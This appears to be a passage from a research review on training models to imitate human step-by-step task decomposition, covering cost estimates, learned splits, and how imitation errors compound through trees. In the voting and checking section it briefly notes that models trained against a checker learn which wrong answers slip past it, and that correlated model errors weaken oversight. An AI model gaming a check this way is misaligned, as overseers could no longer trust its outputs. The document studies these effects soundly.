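During that tuning, Nakano and colleagues held back about 4% of the demonstrations to test how well the clone predicted a person's next action. The clone's answers usually kept improving after its predictions on this held-back set had stopped getting better. Prediction accuracy, such as the 15% match of Ought's GPT-2 model, is therefore an uncertain guide to a worker model's usefulness, whether the figure is high or low.

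The finished system was less reliable on questions unlike those in the recordings. The researchers tested it on a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It was more truthful than plain GPT-3 overall, but when asked whether a wish will succeed if you make it while dreaming of doing something, it found an unreliable page and replied that the power of thought can make wishes come true. The demonstrators had mostly researched sincere questions about how the world works, and their recordings included few examples of doubting the question.

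### Paying writers for their thoughts

Neither OpenAI project recorded people's reasons for their actions. In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, offered prizes for a dataset that would include such reasoning (MIRI, 2021). The dataset was to consist of interactive stories, in which a player types what the hero does and a narrator, the "dungeon master", describes what happens next. Before each passage, the writer was to write down the narrator's thoughts.

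In MIRI's sample, a student at a school of magic hears a shout and asks a friend about it. In the written thoughts, the narrator establishes that another student, Morven, has just found a zombie and will attack it with fire. The friend recognises Morven's voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so he will worry about the building. After these thoughts, the friend says he hopes Morven isn't about to set the academy on fire. Someone reading only the story couldn't have worked out most of this reasoning.

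In this format, writers put reasoning about the imaginary world in plain text, reasoning about the plot in round brackets, and facts to remember later in square brackets, which served the same purpose as notes in a workspace. MIRI told writers in its instructions that it hardly mattered how interesting the story was, because the project was about how the story came to be.

MIRI planned to train the model by step imitation, with thoughts and story passages as the two kinds of step. Let $h$ be the story so far with its earlier thoughts, $t$ the next thought and $s$ the next passage. The model would learn $p(t \mid h)$ in one mode and $p(s \mid h, t)$ in the other. MIRI hoped people could then watch the model plan and change the story by editing a thought.

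Readers of the announcement questioned whether the thoughts would affect the passages. The second mode sees the whole history as well as the thought, so it could learn to write good passages while largely ignoring the thought. The writers might also make up their reasons after deciding what to write. One reader contrasted this with Ought's approach, in which the answer depends on the intermediate steps because the worker has no other information. Another suggested having one person write the thoughts and a second person write the passage, with no other communication between them. This would have turned each step of the story into a small decomposition tree and forced the first person to include everything that mattered in the thoughts. MIRI's sample would have been a fair test, since the line about setting the academy on fire makes sense to someone who has read only the thoughts.

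#### What MIRI received

The plan called for about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, with around 250 words of thoughts per step. That comes to 30 million words, which MIRI expected to take 20 years of authors' time. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. An earlier attempt to build the dataset privately had gone too slowly, and MIRI hoped the money would attract someone able to run a large team of writers.

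In January 2022 MIRI accepted its first partial story, which had 266 steps, and paid the team $5,320. In March 2023 it ended the $20,000 prizes and set the rate for new stories at $10 a step. The project closed in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) thanked the many writers who had contributed but gave no count of finished stories and reported no model trained on them. MIRI had not found the dataset or the manager it was looking for. The field had also changed, and MIRI noted that data it could have used in 2022 wasn't necessarily useful two years later.

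Some of that change came within two months of the announcement, when researchers showed that large models would write out intermediate reasoning if the prompt contained a few examples. MIRI's project, which needed 20 years of writing, then had to compete with a method whose examples could be written in an afternoon. It was unclear whether the prompted reasoning really produced the answer, but the same doubt applied to the thoughts that MIRI was paying for.

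MIRI offered about $20 a step and still had only a fragment after two months, whereas OpenAI's contractors, paid by the hour, recorded thousands of web searches. The contractors generated their recordings by clicking and quoting as they did the job, but MIRI's writers also had to write 250 words of thoughts for every 50 words of story, which is harder than writing the story itself.

### Learning which splits help people

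These datasets still lack data on how to choose a way to divide a task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) collected human data on that choice in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. A language model, rather than people, split up faulty computer programs. People then tried to repair the programs, and the researchers recorded how the repairs went.

The programs were GPT-4's attempts at problems from programming competitions. To split one, a model reorganises it into short functions, each with a description of its subtask, without changing what the program does. The same program can be split in many ways, and Wen and colleagues measured the value of each by the work that followed:

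$$\eta(A_d)=\int_0^T \text{eval}(A_d^t)\,dt$$

Here $A_d$ is the split program, $A_d^t$ is the version a person has reached after $t$ minutes of repairs, $T$ is the time allowed, and eval is the share of tests the program passes. The value is high if people fix most of the program early. Two split programs that both end up passing every test can therefore have very different values if one took 12 minutes to repair and the other 40.

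After each repair, the person also wrote a short critique of how the split had helped or got in the way. One critique was that an overly complex condition should have been divided further. Wen and colleagues then looked for pairs of splits in which one had led to a much better repair than the other and the critiques explained why. They used five such pairs.

Five examples were enough for the main method because the researchers put them in GPT-4's prompt and left the model itself unchanged. With one prompt, GPT-4 criticised a split as a person might after trying to work with it. With another, it revised the split to meet the criticism, and with a third, it chose the best of several revisions.

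#### What the programmers achieved

Thirty programmers took part for a total of 177 hours. Eleven were experts, including six medallists in national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium-level problems but rarely hard ones. The test used 30 problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve.

| | Programs fully repaired without splitting | Programs fully repaired with learned splitting | Speed-up |
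|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 56.7% | 90% | 2.4 times |
| Non-experts | 30% | 63.3% | 3.3 times |

Both groups repaired ten more of the 30 programs, and non-experts with help did about as well as experts without it. People did better with these splits than with splits that GPT-4 produced from ordinary examples, or splits from a simple rule that gave every condition and loop its own function. Almost all the benefit came from hard problems. Splitting made little difference for programs that non-experts could repair in under 25 minutes without help.

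The critiques help explain what worked. One program packed several special cases into a single long condition. GPT-4 moved two of them into separate, clearly named functions, and the people repairing the program quickly noticed that a third case was missing. A worker can check a subtask with a clear boundary for completeness, which is hard to do for a line of code that does several things at once.

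These results come from one kind of task, with an automatic test for every answer. Wen and colleagues did not try programs with subtle errors that people tend to overlook, and the non-experts were still capable programmers. A decomposition worker's answer about transit designs has no hidden tests, so nobody could calculate its value this way.

#### People could not judge the splits by looking

Wen and colleagues also showed people pairs of splits and asked which would be more helpful, without having them do the repairs. People picked the split that had led to better repairs 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 picked it 66.7% of the time with no examples and 78.1% with examples drawn from the repair sessions. The human data improved GPT-4's judgment, but it already had most of its advantage over people without that data.

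If people can't tell a useful split from a useless one until someone has worked with it, many of the subquestions in recorded traces may be poor, and a model that copies the traces faithfully will produce poor subquestions too. Choosing between two finished splits is a different skill from dividing up one's own task, where a worker sees the replies and can change course. But the result still supports the view of Evans and colleagues that people would first have to be taught which decompositions work.

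The repair sessions also suggest a use for parts of a decomposition tree that step imitation ignores. Whoever receives a subquestion finds out whether it was clear and gave enough information to answer it. Ought's software kept the subquestion and the reply. Collecting a line from the recipient about what was missing would have taken little extra effort, and a model could have used it to learn which of the asker's habits to copy.

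## How many recorded steps are needed

Wen and colleagues improved how GPT-4 splits programs with five pairs of examples, while Wu and colleagues used about 100,000 pieces of human work to teach GPT-3 one job. Part of the difference is that GPT-4 had already learned far more than GPT-3. But a model that replaces workers needs data for several purposes, and people arguing about the total often don't distinguish between them.

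A few hundred recorded steps may be enough for the model to learn one rule for splitting questions, such as halving an exponent, but far too few to cover the variety of questions in a tree. A model that has learned to break up construction costs still has to learn how to break up passenger forecasts, and a thousand more construction estimates won't teach it that. If the model's helpers improve during training, as X does in iterated amplification, it also needs fresh steps that show how a person responds to the new answers.

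### The case that splitting is cheap to learn

Christiano and colleagues expect that learning to split real questions will take less human data than learning to answer them, as it did in the 2018 puzzles. They reason that splitting a question with the model's help can't be harder than answering it alone.

Help never makes the work harder to do, since a worker can always ignore it and answer directly. But the number of recorded steps needed depends on how many examples a model needs to learn to copy the work. For permutations, the splitting rule was easy both to apply and to copy. Other questions, such as whether two sentences contradict each other, are ones people can answer at a glance but would struggle to explain. If workers answer such questions directly, H' has to learn the answers themselves, and decomposition no longer reduces the number of examples needed.

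Christiano and colleagues accept that realistic tasks will need far more data than the puzzles did, since modelling a real person might require a high-quality language model. The 2018 totals also include every call to the program during training, without separating the calls used to learn the rule from those used to adjust as X changed.

Stuhlmüller later gave two reasons why the amount of human data might stay reasonable. One is that software can run a demonstrated decomposition on very large outside datasets, which multiplies X's examples. But someone still has to demonstrate each method, and H' still has to learn it. His second reason addresses this problem directly, because a model can first train on another task, such as predicting ordinary text, and then need human steps only for what it hasn't learned.

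Neither reason settles what happens as trees grow. In Ought's thought experiment, every worker has 100 assistants. With four levels of assistants below the top worker, the tree holds about 101 million sessions, or 606 million actions if each session has six. If a model did 90% of the actions, people would still have to do about 61 million of them for a single question. Ought made this general point in its May 2018 talk and concluded that models would have to take over entire subtrees. They would also have to learn to do so from an amount of data that was not exponentially large. Ought said the talk would not address how.

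Iterated amplification never builds the whole tree, so the human data only has to cover the kinds of question in the tree, regardless of how often each kind occurs. The number of kinds may be manageable if the questions deep in the tree resemble those near the top.

### Algorithms learned from a few traces

The most favourable evidence comes from networks that learned to imitate computer programs step by step. In *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, Reed and de Freitas (2015) trained a network on execution traces, which record a program's internal steps. Evans and colleagues later proposed learning from the same kind of record. At every step, Reed and de Freitas's network receives the current procedure and a small part of a scratch pad. It either selects the next procedure and its inputs, or ends the current procedure and returns to the one that called it.

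One of their tasks was bubble sort, a method that repeatedly goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. On lists of 20 digits, the network began to learn from two traces and sorted almost perfectly after eight. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence network needed 64 examples to begin learning and more than 250 to sort well.

The network could also sort longer lists than it had trained on. After training on 1,216 traces, 64 for each list length from 2 to 20, it could sort lists of up to 60 digits, while the ordinary network failed beyond 25. On lists of more than 60 digits, it made sweeps of the wrong length, apparently because it could not count reliably.

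Training on only eight traces is less impressive once the steps are counted. The layout of a trace printed by Reed and de Freitas suggests that sorting 20 digits takes more than 3,000 recorded lines, so eight traces contain about 25,000. Most of these lines repeat the same few moves. A program can generate such traces automatically, but a person would need weeks to write them.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, got much better results by changing how the traces were written. In the original traces, a procedure loops until the job is done, whereas in theirs it handles one piece and then calls itself to handle the rest. Each call resets the network's memory, so the network starts each column of digits with no memory of earlier ones.

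Both versions of each task used the same training problems:

| Task | Traces | Largest training problem | Looping traces | Self-calling traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 3 digits | Correct in all tests, up to 5,000 digits | Correct in all tests, up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort | 100 | 2 numbers | 6.7% correct with 3 numbers, 0% with 8 | 100% correct with up to 90 numbers |
| Topological sort (ordering the points of a network so that every link runs forwards) | 6 | 7 points | Correct in all tests, up to 120 points | Correct in all tests, up to 120 points |
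| Quicksort (dividing a list around one value, then sorting each part) | 4 | 5 numbers | 73.3% correct with 11 numbers, 0% with 70 | 100% correct with up to 70 numbers |

The empty memory explains the difference. If a network's memory covers the whole job, longer jobs produce situations that were not in its training, but clearing the memory keeps the situations short and repetitive. Ought's isolation between workers should have a similar effect on the number of traces needed, but the isolation has to be thorough. When Cai and colleagues made only one of bubble sort's three loops call itself, the network sorted 23% of three-number lists and none with eight numbers.

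In another experiment, they trained a network on just five single-digit sums. With self-calling traces, it could then add long numbers whose columns came from those sums. For instance, it could work out 822 + 233 because it had seen 8 + 2 and 2 + 3. Five examples were enough for it to learn to work leftwards and carry, but there is no reason to expect it to get 7 + 6 right if it has never seen that sum. Evans and colleagues likewise include solutions to the easiest questions in the training data, alongside demonstrations of splitting questions.

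Because there are only ten digits, Cai and colleagues could list every kind of situation that could arise, test the network on all of them, and so prove that it would handle inputs of any length. They note that this becomes infeasible when the inputs are images of handwriting or recordings of speech, because there may be infinitely many cases. It is infeasible for the same reason when workspaces are full of English text.

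Later researchers tried to do without the traces. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) identifies the need for them as the method's one important limitation and replaces them with a specification of each procedure and a test of whether the procedure has finished correctly. This suits sorting, but nobody has such a test for comparing transit designs.

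### Questions that people split by hand

English questions are more varied than digits, but 400 human examples were enough for DecompRC, the system in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019). DecompRC answers questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph, such as which team the most valuable player of a certain basketball tournament plays for. It first asks who the player was, then puts the name into a subquestion about the team.

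The model needs so few examples because it copies each subquestion from the original question with light edits, so it only has to learn where to split the question. People supplied the examples by clicking on two or three words in each of 400 questions, 200 that chain two facts and 200 that place two conditions on one answer. A third type, which compares two things, needed no extra human work because software could find the two names.

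Min and colleagues scored the final answers to 50 chained questions using F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answers and has a maximum of 100. The score was 65.4 when the model that cuts questions into subquestions had trained on 200 examples, and 69.4 when it had trained on 400. The score was 70.8 with subquestions that people wrote freely. The remaining gap of 1.4 points is equivalent to less than one question out of 50.

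Min and colleagues think the cuts depend largely on grammar, which BERT, the language model they started from, had probably already learned. If so, pretraining reduced the number of examples needed, as Stuhlmüller expected. The 400 examples also covered only the cutting, while the parts of the system that answered subquestions and chose between possible decompositions learned from much larger datasets.

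However, copying can't produce every subquestion that is needed. To find out which country the mountain Selun is in, DecompRC would need one subquestion about which canton it is in and another about which country that canton belongs to. The question doesn't mention a canton, so no cut can produce these subquestions. Cutting a question can also remove information needed to answer it. Min and colleagues gave people the subquestions for 50 questions without showing them the originals. There were 15 failures, and the decomposition caused seven of them. In three of those seven, the first subquestion had several correct answers and only the original question showed which one mattered.

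Break, a much larger dataset, contains 83,978 decompositions. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Break It Down*, paid 64 online workers $0.40 per decomposition. This came to about $12 an hour, which implies about two minutes per decomposition. The whole set took about 2,800 hours and cost about $34,000 in wages. Workers had to pass a test first, and they could use only words from the question, a short list of function words, and references to earlier steps. Experts checked 500 of the decompositions and judged 97.4% of them correct.

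A model trained on Break reproduced the human decomposition exactly in 15.7% of test cases for the standard version, in which each step does a single operation, and in 8.3% for a coarser version. But Wolfson and colleagues also read 100 of the model's decompositions and judged 54% of them correct, since many were valid but differed from the worker's.

Imperfect decompositions can still be useful. On a set of hard questions, a question-answering system scored an F1 of 43.3 without decompositions, 52.4 when it used human decompositions to look for relevant paragraphs, and 49.3 when it used the trained model's. The model's decompositions therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement that human ones did, even though the model split almost half the questions wrongly.

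Break's questions mostly contain the words needed to split them into steps. In *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected questions that don't. To answer the title question, a person has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. Their dataset, StrategyQA, has 2,780 yes-or-no questions, each with a decomposition and Wikipedia paragraphs that support the steps.

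To get this variety, Geva and colleagues had to limit how many questions one person could write and reject questions that existing models could answer too easily. Some workers wrote useless first steps, such as asking for everything Aristotle ever used, so the researchers required every step to come with the title of a Wikipedia page likely to contain the answer. People answered 87% of the questions correctly and the best model about 66%, while guessing would get about half right. The model's score depends on splitting, searching and answering together, so we can't tell from it how much of the shortfall came from poor decompositions.

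These datasets also can't teach a model to change course in response to subanswers, and more examples of the same kind would not help. Break's workers saw only the question, and StrategyQA's wrote their steps before anyone had looked up the evidence, so both groups planned the whole decomposition in advance. The construction worker in the transit tree, by contrast, asked about a river bridge only after an answer had mentioned the river. The datasets therefore can't show how many recorded steps a model needs to learn this skill, and the 2018 puzzles remain the main evidence on that.

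### When the questions change

A decomposer may do well on the dataset it was trained on without having learned to split questions in general. Han and Gardent (2025), in *Generating Complex Question Decompositions in the Face of Distribution Shifts*, trained three copies of a language model, each on a different dataset, and tested each copy on all three datasets. The datasets were Break; MuSiQue, whose questions people composed from chains of simpler ones; and 2WikiMultihop, whose questions come from a small set of templates. The table shows how often each copy exactly reproduced the decomposition in the dataset.

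| Training data | Tested on Break | Tested on MuSiQue | Tested on 2WikiMultihop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MuSiQue | 0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| 2WikiMultihop | 0% | 1.1% | 87.4% |

The zeros exaggerate the failure, because the datasets write decompositions differently. Break uses instructions that begin with "Return", while MuSiQue uses ordinary questions, so a model trained on one could sensibly split a question from the other and still get no exact matches. Han and Gardent also measured how many changes would turn the model's decomposition into the correct one, on a scale where 0 means no changes. Scores were 0.02 to 0.23 on familiar datasets and 0.43 to 0.61 on unfamiliar ones. This measure also depends partly on wording, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase comes from bad splitting.

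On 2WikiMultihop, which has few templates to learn, a model got 87% of the decompositions exactly right, but this ability was almost useless elsewhere. More examples from the same templates could hardly have helped. For a project that records workers, this suggests spending money on new kinds of question once the model has learned the existing ones.

Han and Gardent's method needs only five human decompositions per dataset. Four fairly small language models each propose a way to split a question, then rank all the proposals, and another model trains on the top-ranked ones. The trained model split questions about as well as, or better than, larger models that were only prompted with examples. Five examples can be enough because the four models could already split questions to some extent, and the examples mainly show them what form the answer should take. Since those models wrote the decompositions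 used for training, the trained model doesn't learn how any particular group of people would work.

### What the steps would cost

Suppose each worker has 15 minutes per workspace, spending three minutes reading and then two minutes on each of six steps. This fits Ought's limit of a few minutes per step. Suppose also that workers earn $24 an hour, twice the rate for Break, because writing subquestions that depend on earlier answers takes more skill. Each workspace would then cost $6, or $1 per step including reading time.

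The table compares this with paying people for whole answers, where each session provides only one training example.

| Examples | Recorded steps | Answers after 15 minutes | Answers after an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 (417 hours) | $60,000 | $1.9 million |
| 100,000 | $100,000 (4,167 hours) | $600,000 | $19.2 million |
| 1 billion | $1 billion (41.7 million hours) | $6 billion | $192 billion |

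A small organisation could afford to record 10,000 steps, and a well-funded one could afford 100,000. OpenAI's recordings of people searching the web took about 1,550 hours, which is between the times needed to record those two amounts. Recording a billion steps would take about 21,000 people working full-time for a year.

These estimates leave out management, training and checking, and assume that every recording is usable. *MoNaCo* (2025), a dataset of complex questions, started with 1,851 questions and kept 1,315 after decomposition, answering and validation. A similar loss would add about 40% to the cost. The MoNaCo project paid experienced workers $0.50 per decomposition, which is close to the price in Break.

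If every kind of question needed 200 examples, as the two main kinds in DecompRC did, 100,000 steps would cover 500 kinds. That seems like a lot for transit planning but very little for questions in general. The estimate is also optimistic, because each DecompRC example took only a few clicks and the model never had to write a note or react to an answer. Keeping up with better helpers would require more steps. If the helpers changed noticeably ten times during training, and each change required a tenth as many new steps as the original set, the total number of steps would double.

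The table suggests that short time limits save money, in addition to serving Ought's aim of keeping workers from building up unrecorded impressions. One participant in an online discussion of imitating human thought described the limits mainly as a way to save money, since a billion examples of ten minutes' thinking are far easier to collect than a billion of a thousand days' thinking.

Short sessions also cover more questions. At six steps per workspace, 100,000 steps come from nearly 17,000 different questions. If people instead worked on one question for a whole day, with the same three minutes of reading, the steps would cost slightly less, about $81,000 in total, but would come from only about 420 questions. A model could learn those questions in detail and still do badly on new ones.

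The time limit can't shrink indefinitely, because workers have to read the workspace before they can act. With five minutes per workspace, they would have time for one action after reading. The 100,000 steps would then come from 100,000 questions but cost $200,000, and 60% of that would pay for reading.

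## How imitation errors spread through a tree

Suppose a project has paid for 100,000 recorded steps and trained a model that usually does what a worker would do. The model may be reliable enough for one workspace but far too unreliable for a tree with thousands of them. How much its mistakes matter depends on which parts of the work it takes over. Ought's May 2018 talk describes an order in which a model could take over these parts, assuming for simplicity that each workspace has a single action.

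### From reused actions to replaced subtrees

Automation starts with caching, the reuse of recorded actions in identical contexts. Ought later built caching into Affable. Caching requires the recorded action to be sound, because the software will repeat a mistake every time the same context occurs.

A model imitates people in contexts that match no recording, and it has to abstain when it can't predict what a person would do. Predicting Slow Judgments was meant to test this skill. Ought wanted "very few false positives", meaning cases where the model acts although it should have abstained. A needless abstention takes a few minutes of someone's time, but a false positive puts a wrong action into the tree. The model then has to continue from there, so one inappropriate action can lead to a whole series.

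As with the tree of 606 million actions, even perfect abstention leaves people with too much to do. Automating 90% of the actions divides the human work by ten, but if the tree doubles with every level, adding little more than three levels brings the work back to its original amount. After 30 doublings, the tree has $2^{30}$ actions, or about 1.07 billion, and people still have to do about 107 million of them. To leave them only 1,000, the model would have to abstain in only about one in a million contexts.

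The number of false positives also grows with the tree. If the model acts in 90% of the contexts and one in every thousand of its actions is wrong, it takes about 966,000 wrong actions.

In Ought's last stage, as in iterated amplification, a distilled model replaces entire subtrees and has to reproduce their answers faithfully. Ought thought that distilling rich subjects would require substantially better machine learning than existed in 2018, and that some subjects would almost certainly be hard to distill efficiently.

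### The arithmetic of 40 workers

A four-level tree in which every worker above the bottom level asks three subquestions has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 workers. If each worker gets their own step right with probability $p$, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them, then all 40 steps are right with probability $p^{40}$. This is about 45% when $p = 0.98$ and about 96% when $p = 0.999$.

Larger trees need much more reliable workers. In Ought's thought experiment with 10,101 sessions, workers who were 99.9% reliable would get every step right about once in 24,000 attempts. Getting every step right in 95% of attempts would require workers to make only one mistake in about 200,000 sessions.

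The independence assumption matters because if one model does all the work, its mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of question, leaving some trees with many mistakes and others with none. With an error rate of 2%, the share of 40-worker trees with no mistakes could be anywhere from 20%, if no two mistakes fell in the same tree, to 98%, if every worker in a tree made a mistake whenever one did.

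A wrong step also doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If someone overestimates the construction cost of one transit design by 5%, the other design may still be more expensive. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that a worker goes wrong despite having correct subanswers, and $s$ the chance that any one wrong subanswer spoils the worker's answer. If $e_d$ is the error rate of answers with $d$ levels below them, then

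$$e_0=\epsilon, \qquad e_{d+1}=1-(1-\epsilon)(1-s\,e_d)^3$$

With $\epsilon$ at 2%, this gives:

| Chance that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it | Top answer wrong, 4 levels (40 workers) | Top answer wrong, 10 levels (29,524 workers) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 15% | 66% |
| 20% | 4% | 5% |

Because each worker receives three subanswers, the threshold is around a one in three chance that a wrong subanswer makes the worker's own answer wrong. Adding levels does little harm below this threshold, since errors disappear on the way up the tree about as fast as new ones appear, but above it each added level raises the error rate.

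In the permutation puzzles of 2018, one wrong subanswer was normally enough to spoil the result. The shortest-path program tolerated errors better because it compared two suggestions and kept the better one. It is mostly unknown how sensitive real questions are to wrong subanswers. In its talk, Ought listed a similar open question: whether a very large tree would behave chaotically, with small initial differences changing everything, or whether all careful ways of setting it up would lead to much the same behaviour.

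### Voting, checking and shared mistakes

Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spare ones. If three workers answer the same question independently and the majority wins, the answer is right with probability

$$g(p)=3p^2-2p^3$$

as *Augur* (2026), a paper on simulating people's reactions to new products and policies, sets out. At 98% reliability, a vote is right 99.88% of the time. A tree with three workers for each of its 40 questions then gets every step right about 95% of the time, up from 45%, for three times the work.

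Voting can also lower accuracy. By the same formula, if workers answer a yes-or-no question correctly only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 35% of the time. Voting therefore corrects occasional slips but reinforces mistakes that most workers make.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 2% error rate comes from questions on which every copy fails. Voting among three copies then gets all 40 steps right 66% of the time, and voting among a hundred raises this only to 67%. Training separate models may not help much if they learn from the same source. *Augur* includes a proposition that models distilled from one teacher don't make errors independently, because their errors all depend on the teacher's answer. Models that learned from the same few prolific contractors, such as the five who supplied half of the web-search data, might have a milder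 form of this problem.

*Maestro Order* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several models, recommends using different prompts, tools and ideally different models, and measuring how often they disagree. But *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* found that different language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

In iterated amplification, errors can also build up from one round of training to the next, because X learns from answers that depend on several of its earlier answers. In 2016, Christiano proposed alternating steps that make the system more capable with steps that use discussion and voting to make it more reliable. Suppose each answer depends on three subanswers, and three copies vote on each subanswer. If the copies make mistakes independently and the worker who combines the subanswers adds none, a failure rate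 of $\epsilon$ becomes about $9\epsilon^2$, so 2% falls to 0.36%. If the copies share half their mistakes, the 2% rate instead rises to about 3%, and the next round starts at that rate.

Christiano also saw that voting is harder when there are many good answers. Three sensible workers may propose three different first subquestions, each from a different plan. Choosing one commits the group to a plan that the other two workers may not understand well enough to take over if the worker who proposed it fails later. Ought's stateless workers should have less trouble with this, because any plan that lasts beyond one action has to be in the notes, where the others can read it.

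Checking can catch errors without requiring several workers to agree on one answer. If a checker catches nine out of ten wrong answers and sends them back to be redone, 40 workers who are each right 98% of the time will all end up with right answers about 92% of the time. But the checker needs to notice things that the worker missed, and the judges in Ought's last experiment often overlooked missing evidence. A checker can also lose its value if the workers train against it, because they learn which wrong answers it lets through. *Maestro Order* therefore favors checks that don't depend on the model that produced the answer, such as running code or verifying a proof, but few steps in a transit comparison can be checked this way.

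### How a copied worker drifts

So far each worker has had one chance to go wrong, but in practice a worker takes several actions, and an early mistake can make later ones more likely. Suppose a model with the construction question starts by asking how comparable lines were built, instead of what they cost, and gets an answer about tunnelling machines. Nobody in the recordings had to estimate a cost from an answer like that, so the model has no example to follow and its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

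Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the model departs from the expert's choice, measured in situations that the expert reached, and let $T$ be the number of actions. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, with each action costing between 0 and 1, then the model $\hat\pi$ and the expert $\pi^*$ satisfy

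$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

One factor of $T$ arises because the first mistake can happen at any step, and the other because that mistake may spoil every later step.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the number of mistakes does grow with $T^2$, as in the bound, while $\epsilon$ is small. By the paper's formula, a model that errs 2% of the time on the training sequences makes about 0.8 mistakes in nine steps (the length of the construction trace) when it has to continue from its own predictions. Without drift, it would make 0.18. Over 100 steps, it makes about 38 mistakes, compared with 2 without drift.

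This is a good argument for short workspaces. If 40 workers take nine actions each, that is 360 actions. The bound for one long sequence is $360^2\epsilon$, or 129,600$\epsilon$. For 40 separate nine-action sequences, it is $40\times 9^2\epsilon$, or 3,240$\epsilon$, which is 40 times smaller. But the reduction is only that large if the drift stays inside each workspace. A badly worded subquestion or a strange answer passed back up the tree also puts the worker who receives it in an unfamiliar situation.

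### Asking people about the model's own situations

One remedy is to find out what people would do in the situations the model creates. Ross and Bagnell proposed training a separate model for each step, in order, so that each learns from situations produced by the models before it. Separate models become impractical for long tasks. Wu and colleagues used a similar idea with a single model when they trained their book summariser from the bottom up.

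Ross and colleagues therefore proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that trains one model repeatedly:

1. Record the expert at work and train a model on the recordings.
2. Let the model act, and save the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert say what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to all the old ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

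The expert can take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor first model doesn't reach situations that later models will never encounter. The simplest version, in which the expert acts only in the first round, often worked best. DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game, with a person as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert.

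After enough rounds, at least one of the models satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single model could achieve over the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover quickly, $u$ is small and the cost grows in proportion to $T$. When one wrong action ruins the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before. In a workspace, the model can recover from a bad question about tunnelling machines as long as it has enough budget left to ask a better one.

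Iterated amplification already does part of this. Christiano and colleagues keep recording H working with the current version of X, so H' learns how H responds to X's latest mistakes. But H chooses all the subquestions, so the recordings never include what H would do after H' has asked a bad one. In DAgger, H' would work through the question and H would supply the right action at each point. This gap probably mattered little in 2018, when H was a short program with a simple rule, but it could matter much more for a model of a person.

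Corrections need not cost more than ordinary recordings. At the rates assumed earlier, six corrections in one workspace would cost $1 each, compared with $2 each for single corrections in separate workspaces. The worker also has to continue sensibly from notes they would never have written, which is an unfamiliar task. Sometimes the right action will be to delete the notes, and ordinary recordings may contain few examples of that.

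Correcting one mistake may leave others in place. *Learning from Evolving Errors* (2026) trains language models on repairs to their own failed attempts, and gives an example in which a small model multiplied 190 by 153 and got 29,170 instead of 29,070. After receiving guidance on this error, the model fixed it but repeated a separate mistake in simplifying a fraction and returned the same wrong final answer. It got the answer right after a second round.

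### When recordings alone are enough

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can do much better than the older analysis suggested. They looked at cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss for language models and the one given earlier for H'. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of possible models that includes an exact copy of the expert. With $n$ recorded runs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$,

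$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected total reward and $R$ is the most that a run can earn. The older analysis had an additional factor of $T$. If every action can earn up to one point, then $R=T$, and making the task twice as long requires twice as many recordings instead of four times as many. This assumes that the same network handles every step, as a language model does. If each step had its own separate model, the quadratic growth would return.

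The proof looks at the first point where the model and the expert disagree. Until then, they have seen exactly the same situations, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a run is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. Mistakes after the first disagreement can lower the total reward by at most $R$, and training with the logarithmic loss makes disagreement rarer at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the run. This result from Foster and colleagues is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound because it starts from a given number of recordings, whereas their bound starts from a given error rate per step.

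They also proved that under these conditions no method can do better for every set of models, even one that can ask the expert questions during training. In experiments with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, longer runs did not noticeably increase the gap between clone and expert. The gap did grow with sequence length in a task where the model had to close nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complicated network to represent the expert.

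Human workers meet few of these conditions. The experts in the experiments were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so an exact copy was always possible. Probably no model in use can copy a person exactly, and if the best available model still errs at some fixed rate per step, the extra factor of $T$ can return. People also vary in what they do, and when the expert's choices are partly random, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length, whatever the method. The size of this effect depends on how much the choices differ in value. Two workers who word the bridge question differently cause no trouble, but if one of them sometimes forgets the bridge, the model needs many more traces.

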